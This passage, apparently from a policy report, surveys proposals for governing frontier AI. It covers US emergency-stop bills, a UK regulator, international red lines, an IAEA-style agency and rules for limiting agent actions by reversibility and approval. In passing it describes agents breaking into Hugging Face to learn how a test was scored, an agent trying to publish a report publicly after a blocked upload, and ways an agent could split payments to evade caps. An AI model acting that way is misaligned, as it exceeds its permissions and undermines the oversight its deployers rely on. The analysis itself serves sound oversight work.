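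A judge with a lifetime appointment has less reason than a cabinet secretary to punish a critic of the president or help a friend. The company would also get a hearing from someone who had not already taken a position. Anthropic has an interest in this protection because such an order might one day target it. The public has an interest too, since people are more likely to accept a strong power if they trust the person using it.

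Critics can fairly call the draft weak, because it gives the government no power to refuse a model in advance. The department would need enough evidence to convince a court before it could stop anything, which may be very difficult when the danger lies in what a model might do next. Baker Botts note that none of the incidents AI laboratories recently disclosed caused deaths on a large scale or more than $1 billion in damage. The draft concerns future harm, so the department could still have argued in July that 700 agents attacking another company showed a much larger risk. A judge might well have replied that nobody had died and that the agents had broken into a platform to find out how a test was scored.

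Speed is probably a smaller problem than it seems, because American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within days, sometimes hours, before a full hearing. It is less clear whether a judge could evaluate the evidence, since they would have to choose under pressure between government engineers and the people who had trained the model. An independent technical adviser to the court might help. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, technical officials advise the Secretary before the order and a judge reviews it afterwards. This is faster, but the company bears the consequences of any mistake until the review.

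Other members of Congress have proposed variations. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November. A different proposal with the same name, from Senator Mark Warner, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead the testing of AI models.

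### Licensing, a veto and a temporary commission

The Trump administration opposes requiring approval before new models are released. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models and rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation, although it includes some national security measures. The administration's main alternative so far is the voluntary White House accord.

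Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but the president can veto their bills. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new Congress to want heavy-handed regulation. He argues that the need to avoid a veto could instead produce light rules that address the central concerns without sacrificing innovation.

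The vote counts support his prediction. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majority at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if every member votes, so Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. They would need four Republican votes even to end Senate debate on most bills. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has little chance under these conditions.

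A proposal's chances of passing don't show whether it would work. Light rules cost less and let companies release useful products sooner, whereas a licensing agency may keep a valuable medicine-discovery model off the market for months because its staff are busy. If the agency existed mainly to guard against unlikely harms, the delay could easily do more harm than it prevented. The case for light rules is weaker when the harm can't be undone, because a company that has caused a catastrophe can't pay for it afterwards. An emergency power is an option between licensing and no regulation. It would leave most models alone and cost the industry little unless it was used.

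Some Republicans, including Obernolte, seem willing to go that far. In September, senior senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) names the negotiators as the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, then majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would have let companies challenge a block in federal court. The senators had not published a text, and they had not settled how much power the government should have or who would run the safety tests.

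Baird thinks Congress should not choose a design yet. The commission she proposes would report for the first time within six months. Its members would include congressional leaders, former officials, independent experts and representatives of the public and of companies, including AI developers. They would answer four questions:

1. What should the federal government do about AI, and what abilities does it have or need?
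2. What are developers and deployers each responsible for, and how should the government enforce this?
3. How should companies, agencies and allied countries share information about risks?
4. Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

The first question especially matters for the bills that rely on the Department of Commerce. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation can evaluate models, but it is part of NIST, which, as Baird points out, develops consensus standards and is not a regulator. A Secretary who had to decide within days whether a model was dangerous would need many more technical staff than a standards body requires.

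Baird cites as a precedent a national security task force that she helped to convene in 2002, when she ran the Markle Foundation. It produced a plan for sharing intelligence within its first six months, and she says agencies began to follow it before the official 9/11 Commission had finished. The example favours her case, and she was involved in it herself. Agencies also need less new law to share information than to shut down a company's model.

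A commission could also become a respectable way to postpone a decision. If Congress created one in January 2027, its first report would arrive in July 2027, a year after the Hugging Face break-in, and legislation would take longer still. Baird would address this by requiring embedded reviewers and government safety reviews immediately, while the commission works on the rest. That is sensible, but those steps would also need an act of Congress, which the president could veto.

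### A rights regulator for the United Kingdom

The British proposal appears in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026 by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament. The committee had held ten oral evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. Witnesses told it about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason.

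The committee wants a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The bill would ban the most dangerous uses of AI, regulate others according to their risk, and provide strong penalties. These rules would not depend on how much computing power a developer used, so a small program that ranks prisoners could face strict limits, though none of the American bills described above would cover it. But a rights regulator might not act on a frontier model used only for a company's own research until the model had harmed somebody.

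The committee also objects that large developers can pass liability on to deployers, who often have less money and less ability to find the fault. It wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. For an agent that pays invoices, that would sometimes be the developer, who trained the model, and sometimes the deployer, who decided that it could spend £50,000 without approval. The regulator would have to divide responsibility between them case by case or write rules for dividing it.

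Appeals in the American bills mostly protect developers against mistaken orders, whereas the committee is more concerned with the right to an effective remedy for people harmed by an AI system. Many of these people don't know that an organisation used AI to make a decision about them, so a right of appeal would be of little use to them unless the organisation had to tell them.

Some people doubt that Britain needs another regulator. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, which covered a February session of the committee's inquiry, reports that at least 13 regulators already have some responsibility for AI. Regulators told the committee that legal powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation. A new body would also need specialists, and could end up hiring them from these regulators. An older official inquiry, covered in ITPro's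 *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*, concluded that existing regulators should adapt to AI in their own fields, with help from a statutory advisory body.

The committee replies that no single body coordinates the existing regulators, so some people harmed by AI systems have no regulator to complain to. For example, a worker wrongly flagged by software may have a complaint that involves employment, discrimination and data protection. A coordinating regulator could help with such complaints while leaving medical AI to the medicines regulator and financial AI to the financial regulator. It would be cheaper than a body that took over everything, but unless it had the authority to settle disputes between the thirteen existing regulators, it would only add another.

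The government may have something else in mind. It promised legislation on the most advanced models, but a witness complained of delays in a statement published by the UK Parliament, and quoted the government's description of the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". Such a law might eventually give AISI or a successor the power to stop a frontier model, which AISI lacks, but it would not help the prisoners and workers in the committee's evidence. The government had two months, until mid-November, to respond to the committee. The minister for AI has attended Cabinet since July. The committee took this as a hopeful sign, but observed that the government's approach had so far concentrated on economic growth.

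## Proposals for an international body

A national regulator can do little about an AI agent that a company runs from another country. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). An Australian regulator could hardly have inspected OpenAI's test environments beforehand. Cases like this are the main argument for international rules on what AI systems may do and an international body to check that countries and companies follow them.

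### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

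The campaign distinguishes forbidden uses, which are things people may not do with AI, from forbidden behaviours, which are things the system itself may not do. Its examples of forbidden uses include giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons, deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and running social scoring or mass surveillance. Forbidden behaviours include a system copying or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation, or continuing to run after people have lost control and tried to shut it down.

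Bans on uses resemble Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, and courts know how to apply them because each violation involves someone who chose to break the rule. Such bans would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, since nobody used the agents to attack it. A ban on behaviours could cover such a case, but a developer would have to know in advance what its system might do.

The two categories overlap in practice. Under behaviours, the Global Call lists a ban on the uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, but releasing an agent is something a company does. The ban would probably not have covered OpenAI's research model, because the model was unreleased.

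These are only illustrations. The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. This makes signing easier, but it also makes the signatures weak evidence of agreement on any one prohibition. The organisers report that the same six subjects came up independently at each of their six workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. That is mildly encouraging, although people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to support them already.

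A future treaty would have three parts:

1. a clear list of prohibitions;
2. methods of verification that outsiders can audit;
3. an independent body, set up by the member countries, to oversee the treaty.

National governments would do most of the enforcing. They would license advanced systems, require audits, issue stop orders and punish violations. An international technical body would mainly carry out inspections, independently checking whether systems from any company or country comply. It would also write standard auditing procedures.

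### How far governments have come

Governments are almost certain to miss the deadline. The closest they have come to meeting it is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September 2026. The 22 leaders who endorsed it include those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. They want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. They also ask UN members to consider creating a new institution that would write standards, help with verification and convene governments once AI systems passed certain capability thresholds.

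The statement is not binding, specifies no thresholds and creates no agency (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Stubb would personally like a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but he left the form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown.

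The Global Call had a more modest milestone for the end of 2026, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers launching them. The September statement falls a little short of this too, since it is about exploring an institution rather than negotiating a treaty. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that on 24 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who leaves office in December, was still asking countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks, now within a year.

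The talks on autonomous weapons are a worse sign. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on an agreement, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting them. Instead, a UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to spend two more years working on a possible accord. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) said that Russia and the United States had blocked stronger language, and that most countries supported working towards a treaty.

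The campaign had listed limits on these weapons among those that could win broad international consensus. Broad support was not enough, because it did not include the countries that would have had to give something up. A ban on helping people make biological weapons might do better, since most governments would have to give up very little.

### Two earlier designs

In March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere, agreed on five red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) holds that no AI system should:

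- have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and take part;
- take actions to unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

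Unlike the later campaign, the scientists endorsed specific prohibitions. All five concern what a system does or could do, regardless of who uses it. The fifth is needed to check compliance with the other four, because a regulator cannot rely on tests of a system that can mislead it.

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. He wants industry standards and national governments to deal with most risks from AI, and the agency would enforce only a short list of prohibitions. The main one covers autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and systems that people may be unable to control or contain.

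He would also require states to prevent the deployment of any AI system that can't be traced to an owner, operator or manufacturer. Agents have no equivalent of a licence plate, and he thinks a register of every system would be unworkable. He suggests instead that systems identify themselves or carry a digital signature, and that investigators trace those that don't.

| | Global Call | IDAIS | Chesterman |
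|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | Left to later negotiation | Five, all on what AI systems do or can do | Autonomous weapons, uncontrollable systems and untraceable systems |
| Who checks | National regulators and an international technical body | National regulators, whose rules face an international audit | States, with an international agency |
| Pressure on violators | Penalties under national law | Loss of access to global markets | Graduated measures, with the UN Security Council as a last resort |

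The scientists' idea of restricting market access has the advantage that willing countries could start without waiting for the UN. It would work best against small countries that tried to attract developers with lax rules, because few governments could do without American or Chinese technology.

### What the IAEA does

In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that an international organisation take exclusive control of atomic power, from the raw materials to the power stations, but the Soviet Union refused. In 1953 President Eisenhower suggested instead that countries get help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up trying to build a bomb. The IAEA began work in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, it checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material to make them.

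In simplified form, the checks work like this:

1. A country declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it.
2. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, by weighing and sampling the material and by placing seals and cameras.
3. The Board of Governors, a group of member states that meets five times a year, decides whether the country has complied.
4. The Board can report a breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The IAEA has no power to do either.

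The second step relies on simple accounting:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find 519 kg, the missing kilogram may be a measurement error. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA treats 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb, so its inspectors know how large a gap they must be able to detect.

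### Software, behaviour and uranium

Counting stock to detect theft doesn't work for AI models, because someone can steal a model's weights by copying them and leave the original in place. An agency could instead count the specialised chips used for training, since a building full of them is hard to hide. The scientists' proposal to register large training runs relies on something similar. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so counting chips would mostly help before the model exists.

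There is also no amount of bad behaviour equivalent to the 25 kg threshold for uranium. Uranium weighs the same no matter who inspects it, but an AI system's behaviour depends on the test. The agent that ran past coins, for example, looked safe as long as the coin was at the end of the level. Inspectors could show that a system had crossed a red line in their tests, but they could not show with the same confidence that it never would.

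Peaceful and military uses are also easier to separate for nuclear material than for AI. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium far less enriched than a bomb needs, so a stock of highly enriched uranium needs an explanation. By contrast, an AI system's ability to find software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the attackers who exploit them.

The political differences may matter more than the technical ones. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises kept theirs. Chesterman notes that the agency was "essentially irrelevant" to the Cold War arms race, according to its own official history. The companies that an AI agency would most need to inspect are in two of those five powers, the United States and China. Both can veto any action by the Security Council, so the last step of the IAEA's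 procedure would fail in the cases that mattered most.

The original bargain is hard to reproduce for the same reason. Chesterman suggests that countries without advanced AI would gain access to its benefits, while the leading powers would avoid the widespread proliferation of dangerous systems. That gives smaller countries a reason to join. But the United States and China would most want assurance about each other, which the United States and the Soviet Union got largely through arms control treaties they negotiated directly.

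A board that meets five times a year would also have been far too slow to stop the attack on Hugging Face. It might do better at the slower work of checking whether a developer had fixed the causes.

Two of the IAEA's less famous functions, setting safety standards and receiving accident reports, would transfer more easily because neither requires counting software. The IAEA's safety standards are not binding, but countries rely on them when they write their own laws. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which the Soviet authorities were slow to admit, countries agreed to notify the IAEA or their neighbours of accidents that might spread dangerous radiation across borders. Chesterman's proposed agency would receive similar warnings about AI. He expects governments to accept a duty to give such warnings soon after the first real AI emergency, if not before.

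The IAEA is also fairly cheap to run. Chesterman put its budget at $700 million and its staff at around 2,500, less than a quarter of the size of Tokyo's fire department. An AI agency of that size would be affordable, though it would have to compete with AI developers for a small group of specialists.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN already has a standing body of AI experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in 2025 and appoints its 40 members from a list that the Secretary-General recommends. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments.

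In its July 2026 report, the panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may not get it until too late (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Salvaggio criticised the report's definition of AI for leaving out the people responsible. In September, the panel published a brief on AI agents that described the break-in at Hugging Face.

The panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy. It cannot set a limit, inspect a developer or stop a system, and it has no equivalent of the EU panel's qualified alert. Governments that distrust each other or the companies may still find a shared account of the facts useful. The Global Call suggested that the panel publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable. That seems a good use of the panel, though diplomats would still have to turn its findings into rules.

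UN member states can discuss such proposals at the new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July. Agreement will be slow. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that reaching it among 193 member states was "almost impossible". That month the UN also launched an AI for Good Global Commission to expand access to AI and build trust. Its members include heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, but Stokel-Walker reports complaints that it has none from civil society or universities.

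### The American objection

On 23 September, at the Security Council's first meeting on the safety of frontier AI, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected the idea of an international body. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He accepted international dialogue as long as it did not lead to global governance.

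His speech and other statements by the administration contain four arguments:

1. Laws should come from people whom voters elect. Kratsios said Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans, and told other governments to do the same for their own people.
2. Central control would slow the technology down. In India in February, he said AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control" (The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*).
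3. The United States is already acting. It tests new models with the companies, coordinates the repair of software flaws, and can use existing law against harmful uses.
4. The United States is in a race with China that it means to win, as Trump told the General Assembly the day before.

The first argument is strong against a general regulator, because officials from dozens of governments, many of them unelected, would decide what American companies may sell, and no voter could remove them. The argument is weaker against a treaty with a short list of prohibitions, which would bind the United States only if it chose to join. National regulation also has this accountability problem for people abroad, since Australians cannot vote out the American officials who decide how closely to supervise OpenAI.

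Supporters of an international body can respond to the second argument that they are asking for little. The September statement does not seek a pause, and the Global Call describes red lines as the lowest common denominator on which countries can agree. But the list of red lines may grow, and testing every advanced model before deployment would take time even if nearly all of them passed.

The heads of two leading American developers disagreed with Kratsios at the same meeting. Sam Altman said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Dario Amodei wanted countries to ban AI-assisted work on biological weapons, test models to a shared standard, improve verification and report serious incidents internationally. Their companies would benefit if foreign rivals had to follow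 the same rules, so they are not neutral, but they also know a good deal about what national testing misses.

The hardest objection to answer is that countries are racing each other to lead in AI. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, told the Council that loss of control is a danger "none can contain alone". If he is right, two rival countries would both gain from a limit that both obeyed. Each would still gain more by cheating while the other complied, so the agreement would depend on inspections, and inspectors might steal the secrets that give a country its lead.

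The campaign's historical examples support this point about inspections. Countries negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, but it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme after joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate that has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, though physical stockpiles of that size are easier to inspect than AI systems.

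Willing countries could also go ahead without the great powers, as they did with the treaty banning landmines. The 22 leaders could set common conditions for models sold in their countries, and many developers would probably comply to keep their customers there. These conditions would not cover models that an American or Chinese developer uses only for its own research.

China's support for the UN is more limited than it may appear. At the Council meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, and attacked "certain major Powers" for seeking "digital hegemony" (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). But China did not sign the September statement, and its call for a central UN role does not commit it to letting foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

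### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a regular dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their Washington summit in September, they added a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned another round of talks by November.

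The White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

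Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, at least on paper. But "involve" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a list of hundreds, and neither understanding includes a way to check compliance. Trump also repeated his opposition to global AI rules on the trip (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

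Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows. China believes it can still catch up, which makes it hard for either side to accept restraint. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected.

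An incident channel needs much less trust than a treaty, because each side decides what to report. But in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. The FRONTIER Act would create such a reporting duty across the United States.

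Even a legal duty to report helps only once the company knows what its agents have done. OpenAI found the stolen Hugging Face credentials a week after the break-in ended. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, then during that week American officials relying on OpenAI would have had nothing to tell Beijing, and Chinese officials might have wondered whether the attack was deliberate.

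## Writing a limit that can be checked

Whoever enforces a limit, whether a company's own security team or inspectors under a treaty, has to establish whether an AI system has broken it. This is much easier for some kinds of limit than for others:

| What the limit restricts | What it catches | What it misses | How someone detects a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon | Dangerous abilities that nobody has yet used | Harm by weaker systems, and abilities that tests fail to bring out | By testing the model |
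| Use, such as live face recognition by police | A person's decision to use AI for a forbidden purpose | Harm during a permitted use, such as the break-in at Hugging Face | Through complaints, inspections and records of purpose |
| Action, such as paying an invoice without approval | The forbidden step, whatever the reason for it | Steps nobody listed, and harmless steps that add up | From a log of the agent's requests |
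| Operating conditions, such as a sandbox or a driverless car's approved area | Any departure from the approved conditions | Bad decisions within those conditions, as when the Cruise car pulled over | From network monitors or location data |

Limits on use are hard to apply in advance because one system can serve many purposes. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively place nearly 40% of 106 AI uses in the EU's risk categories. A legal AI agent that analyses leases, for example, might become high-risk once a lease leads to a lawsuit, because its work would then be close to weighing evidence for a court.

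Limits on actions and operating conditions are easier to check because software outside the model can record or block each attempt. OpenAI's ban on internet access could be checked this way. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody stopped the test.

Capability limits are the most expensive to check, but the other three kinds can't fully replace them. For example, someone who steals a model that can help design a pathogen will run it without the software that blocks forbidden actions.

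### A cap on agency

Another option is to restrict how strongly a system tends to act on its own. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring the "agency" of agents built on large language models (LLMs) and capping it. Regulators could set lower caps in sensitive fields and an absolute ceiling for all systems. Boddy and Joseph treat agency as separate from intelligence and divide it into three dimensions:

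- preference rigidity, or how consistently a system keeps the same preferences from one task to the next;
- independent operation, or how far it proceeds on its own assumptions without asking a person;
- goal persistence, or how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail.

They would measure each dimension with a linear probe, a simple formula that researchers train to detect a property from the numbers inside a model while it works. The operator would choose a target between −1 and 1, as if setting a slider. Whenever the probe's reading was off target, the system would adjust the model's internal numbers h:

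new h = h + αv

Here v is the direction in which the numbers move when the property gets stronger, and α is the size of the push. A feedback loop would adjust α until the reading reached the target. A regulator could then require, for example, that an agent handling payments keep its persistence below 0.2.

Such a cap could reduce the risk of actions nobody had thought to list. Boddy and Joseph also expect it to be harder to fool than output monitoring, because a model might manipulate what it writes more easily than the internal numbers that produce the text.

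The evidence for this is indirect. In 2024 Chen and colleagues used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Boddy and Joseph report no experiment on agency and acknowledge that their approach still needs validation. Persistence is a pattern across many steps, unlike a single attribute such as a user's age, and may not correspond to any one direction v.

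Experiments would have to show that turning down the slider changes what an agent does over a long task, and that the change reduces harm. They would also have to show that a setting means the same thing in different models, which is doubtful. One unit of α shifts the probe's reading by one standard deviation, so if the readings vary twice as much in one model as in another, the same setting shifts them twice as far.

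Less agency may not always be safer, either. The agent that ran Anthropic's vending machine gave discounts to people who asked, so it would probably have scored low on preference rigidity, and its owners would have wanted it to score higher. Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure might keep high persistence for reliability, but AISI listed persistence among the causes of its July incident. A deployer could also get around a cap on persistence with a few lines of ordinary code that restarts the model whenever it gives up. Regulators have good reason to fund this research, but they don't yet have a number they could responsibly write into a permit.

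### Drafting a rule on irreversible actions

A rule about actions requires no new science. China's three classes of decision and the EU advisers' concern about reversibility both point towards a rule like "no irreversible action without approval". A regulator has to define "irreversible" before applying that rule to the invoice agent.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines an irreversible effect as one that the software running the agent cannot undo by itself. By this definition, sending an email is irreversible, and so is any payment that cannot be recovered without the bank's help. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds a middle category, "compensable", for actions that someone can make up for afterwards.

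Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes and suggest a level of permission for each. They count an action as fully restorable only if someone has saved the earlier state, the agent or its user has the authority to put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Applied to the invoice agent, their scheme might look like this:

| Class | Example | Permission |
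|---|---|---|
| No effect | Check an invoice against the purchase order | The agent may act alone |
| Restorable | Correct an entry in a private ledger, after saving a copy | The agent may act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | Schedule a payment that the company can cancel for a fixed fee | The agent must ask, unless the payment fits a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | Change who can use the company's bank account | The agent must ask every time |
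| Irreversible | Send money that the company cannot recall | The agent may never do this on its own authority |

The rest of the rule could read as follows:

1. An action that is missing from the list counts as irreversible.
2. Software outside the model checks the class of each action and holds it until the right person approves. That person needs the authority to approve this payment as well as a login that allows it.
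3. The deployer keeps a record that the agent cannot alter. For each action, it shows the payee and amount, the class, the rule applied, who approved it and what they saw on the screen.
4. Before first use, and after any change to the model, its tools or its instructions, the deployer runs the agent on 3,000 realistic tasks in a copy of the payment system. Some of the tasks have no legitimate solution. The agent passes if it never completes an action without the required approval.
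5. If the software blocks three requests in a row, or 20 in one session, a person must approve every action from then on.
6. If any hard-to-recover or irreversible action goes through without approval, the agent loses its payment tool until the deployer has found the cause and repeated the test.

The numbers in the fifth clause come from Claude Code, a coding agent described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An automated check reviews its actions, and the agent returns to manual approval when the number of blocked actions reaches those limits.

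The first clause is cautious, and it would cause many interruptions until the list was fairly complete. The alternative is to have another AI model classify new tools as the agent finds them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built such a classifier and simulated a ban on each category of action. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in banned categories.

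The last two clauses depend on someone having foreseen what trouble would look like. Gardhouse and colleagues make this point about emergency stops in general, and add that returning a system to an earlier state works only if a safe state exists, which it may not after an irreversible action. Suspending the invoice agent would prevent further bad payments but wouldn't reverse any already made.

### Where the wording fails

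People can disagree about which class a tool belongs in even when they have the definitions. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can call, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. His ratings matched the draft for 75 of 148 tools, and 67 of the other 73 ratings put the tool in a less reversible class. Because Sufi helped write the scheme and used AI in his review, the result is weak evidence of how often independent reviewers would agree. But it suggests that a regulator should publish worked examples with its definitions.

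Some of the disagreement may arise because reversibility depends on circumstances. In the same paper's experiments, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Restoring a whole saved copy of a file worked perfectly if nobody had edited the file since, but if a colleague had, it erased the colleague's work every time. "Restorable" therefore needs conditions, such as how long the copy lasts and who else can change the file.

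Harmless steps can also add up to a forbidden result. Suppose the invoice agent replaces a supplier's bank details in the company's records, then pays that supplier's next invoice from the approved budget. The first step is restorable because the old details are on file. Each step complies with the rule, but together they may send the money to a fraudster. An agent could also split a £9,000 payment into 20 payments of £450 to stay under a £500 cap.

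The remedy is to classify an action according to what came before it. The first payment after a change of bank details could count as irreversible, and the cap could apply to the total that all of the company's agents pay to each account per week.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule of this type for data leaks. Once an agent has read any data, their software treats every later action that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied the rule to recordings of earlier tests, including 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action. It would have paused all 29, while a simpler rule that requires approval before every change would have paused 18. Over 1,209 harmless runs, their rule would have interrupted work 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule.

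The 11 extra cases all depended on treating a web page visit as a possible leak, which makes sense because an agent can hide data in the address it requests. But these were recordings, so nobody knows whether a user would have refused the action or what the agent would have tried next.

A limit that bars an agent from an action should also bar any other way of reaching the same result. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that did more than they had asked while staying within their permissions. The study also points out that agents are designed to look for another route when someone refuses a request. In an example Anthropic gives from its own offices, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it. A limit of this kind is harder for software to check than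 a list of actions, because someone has to judge what counts as the same result.

### Approval without reading

The drafted rule also assumes that people read what they approve. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, but this alone is weak evidence that they don't read them, because most requests are probably routine. In a more informative experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

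Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is usually called approval fatigue. But fatigue only partly explains why testers approved dangerous commands, since they approved about five in six even early in a session.

If the limit had been worded "no irreversible action without approval", the other 910 testers' approvals would all have counted as compliance. An inspector who checked only whether an approval was on file would have found nothing wrong.

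Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused only six that the check would have allowed, so in this experiment adding human review to the check would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%. However, Anthropic was promoting the automated check. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, and people guarding their own company's money may well be more careful.

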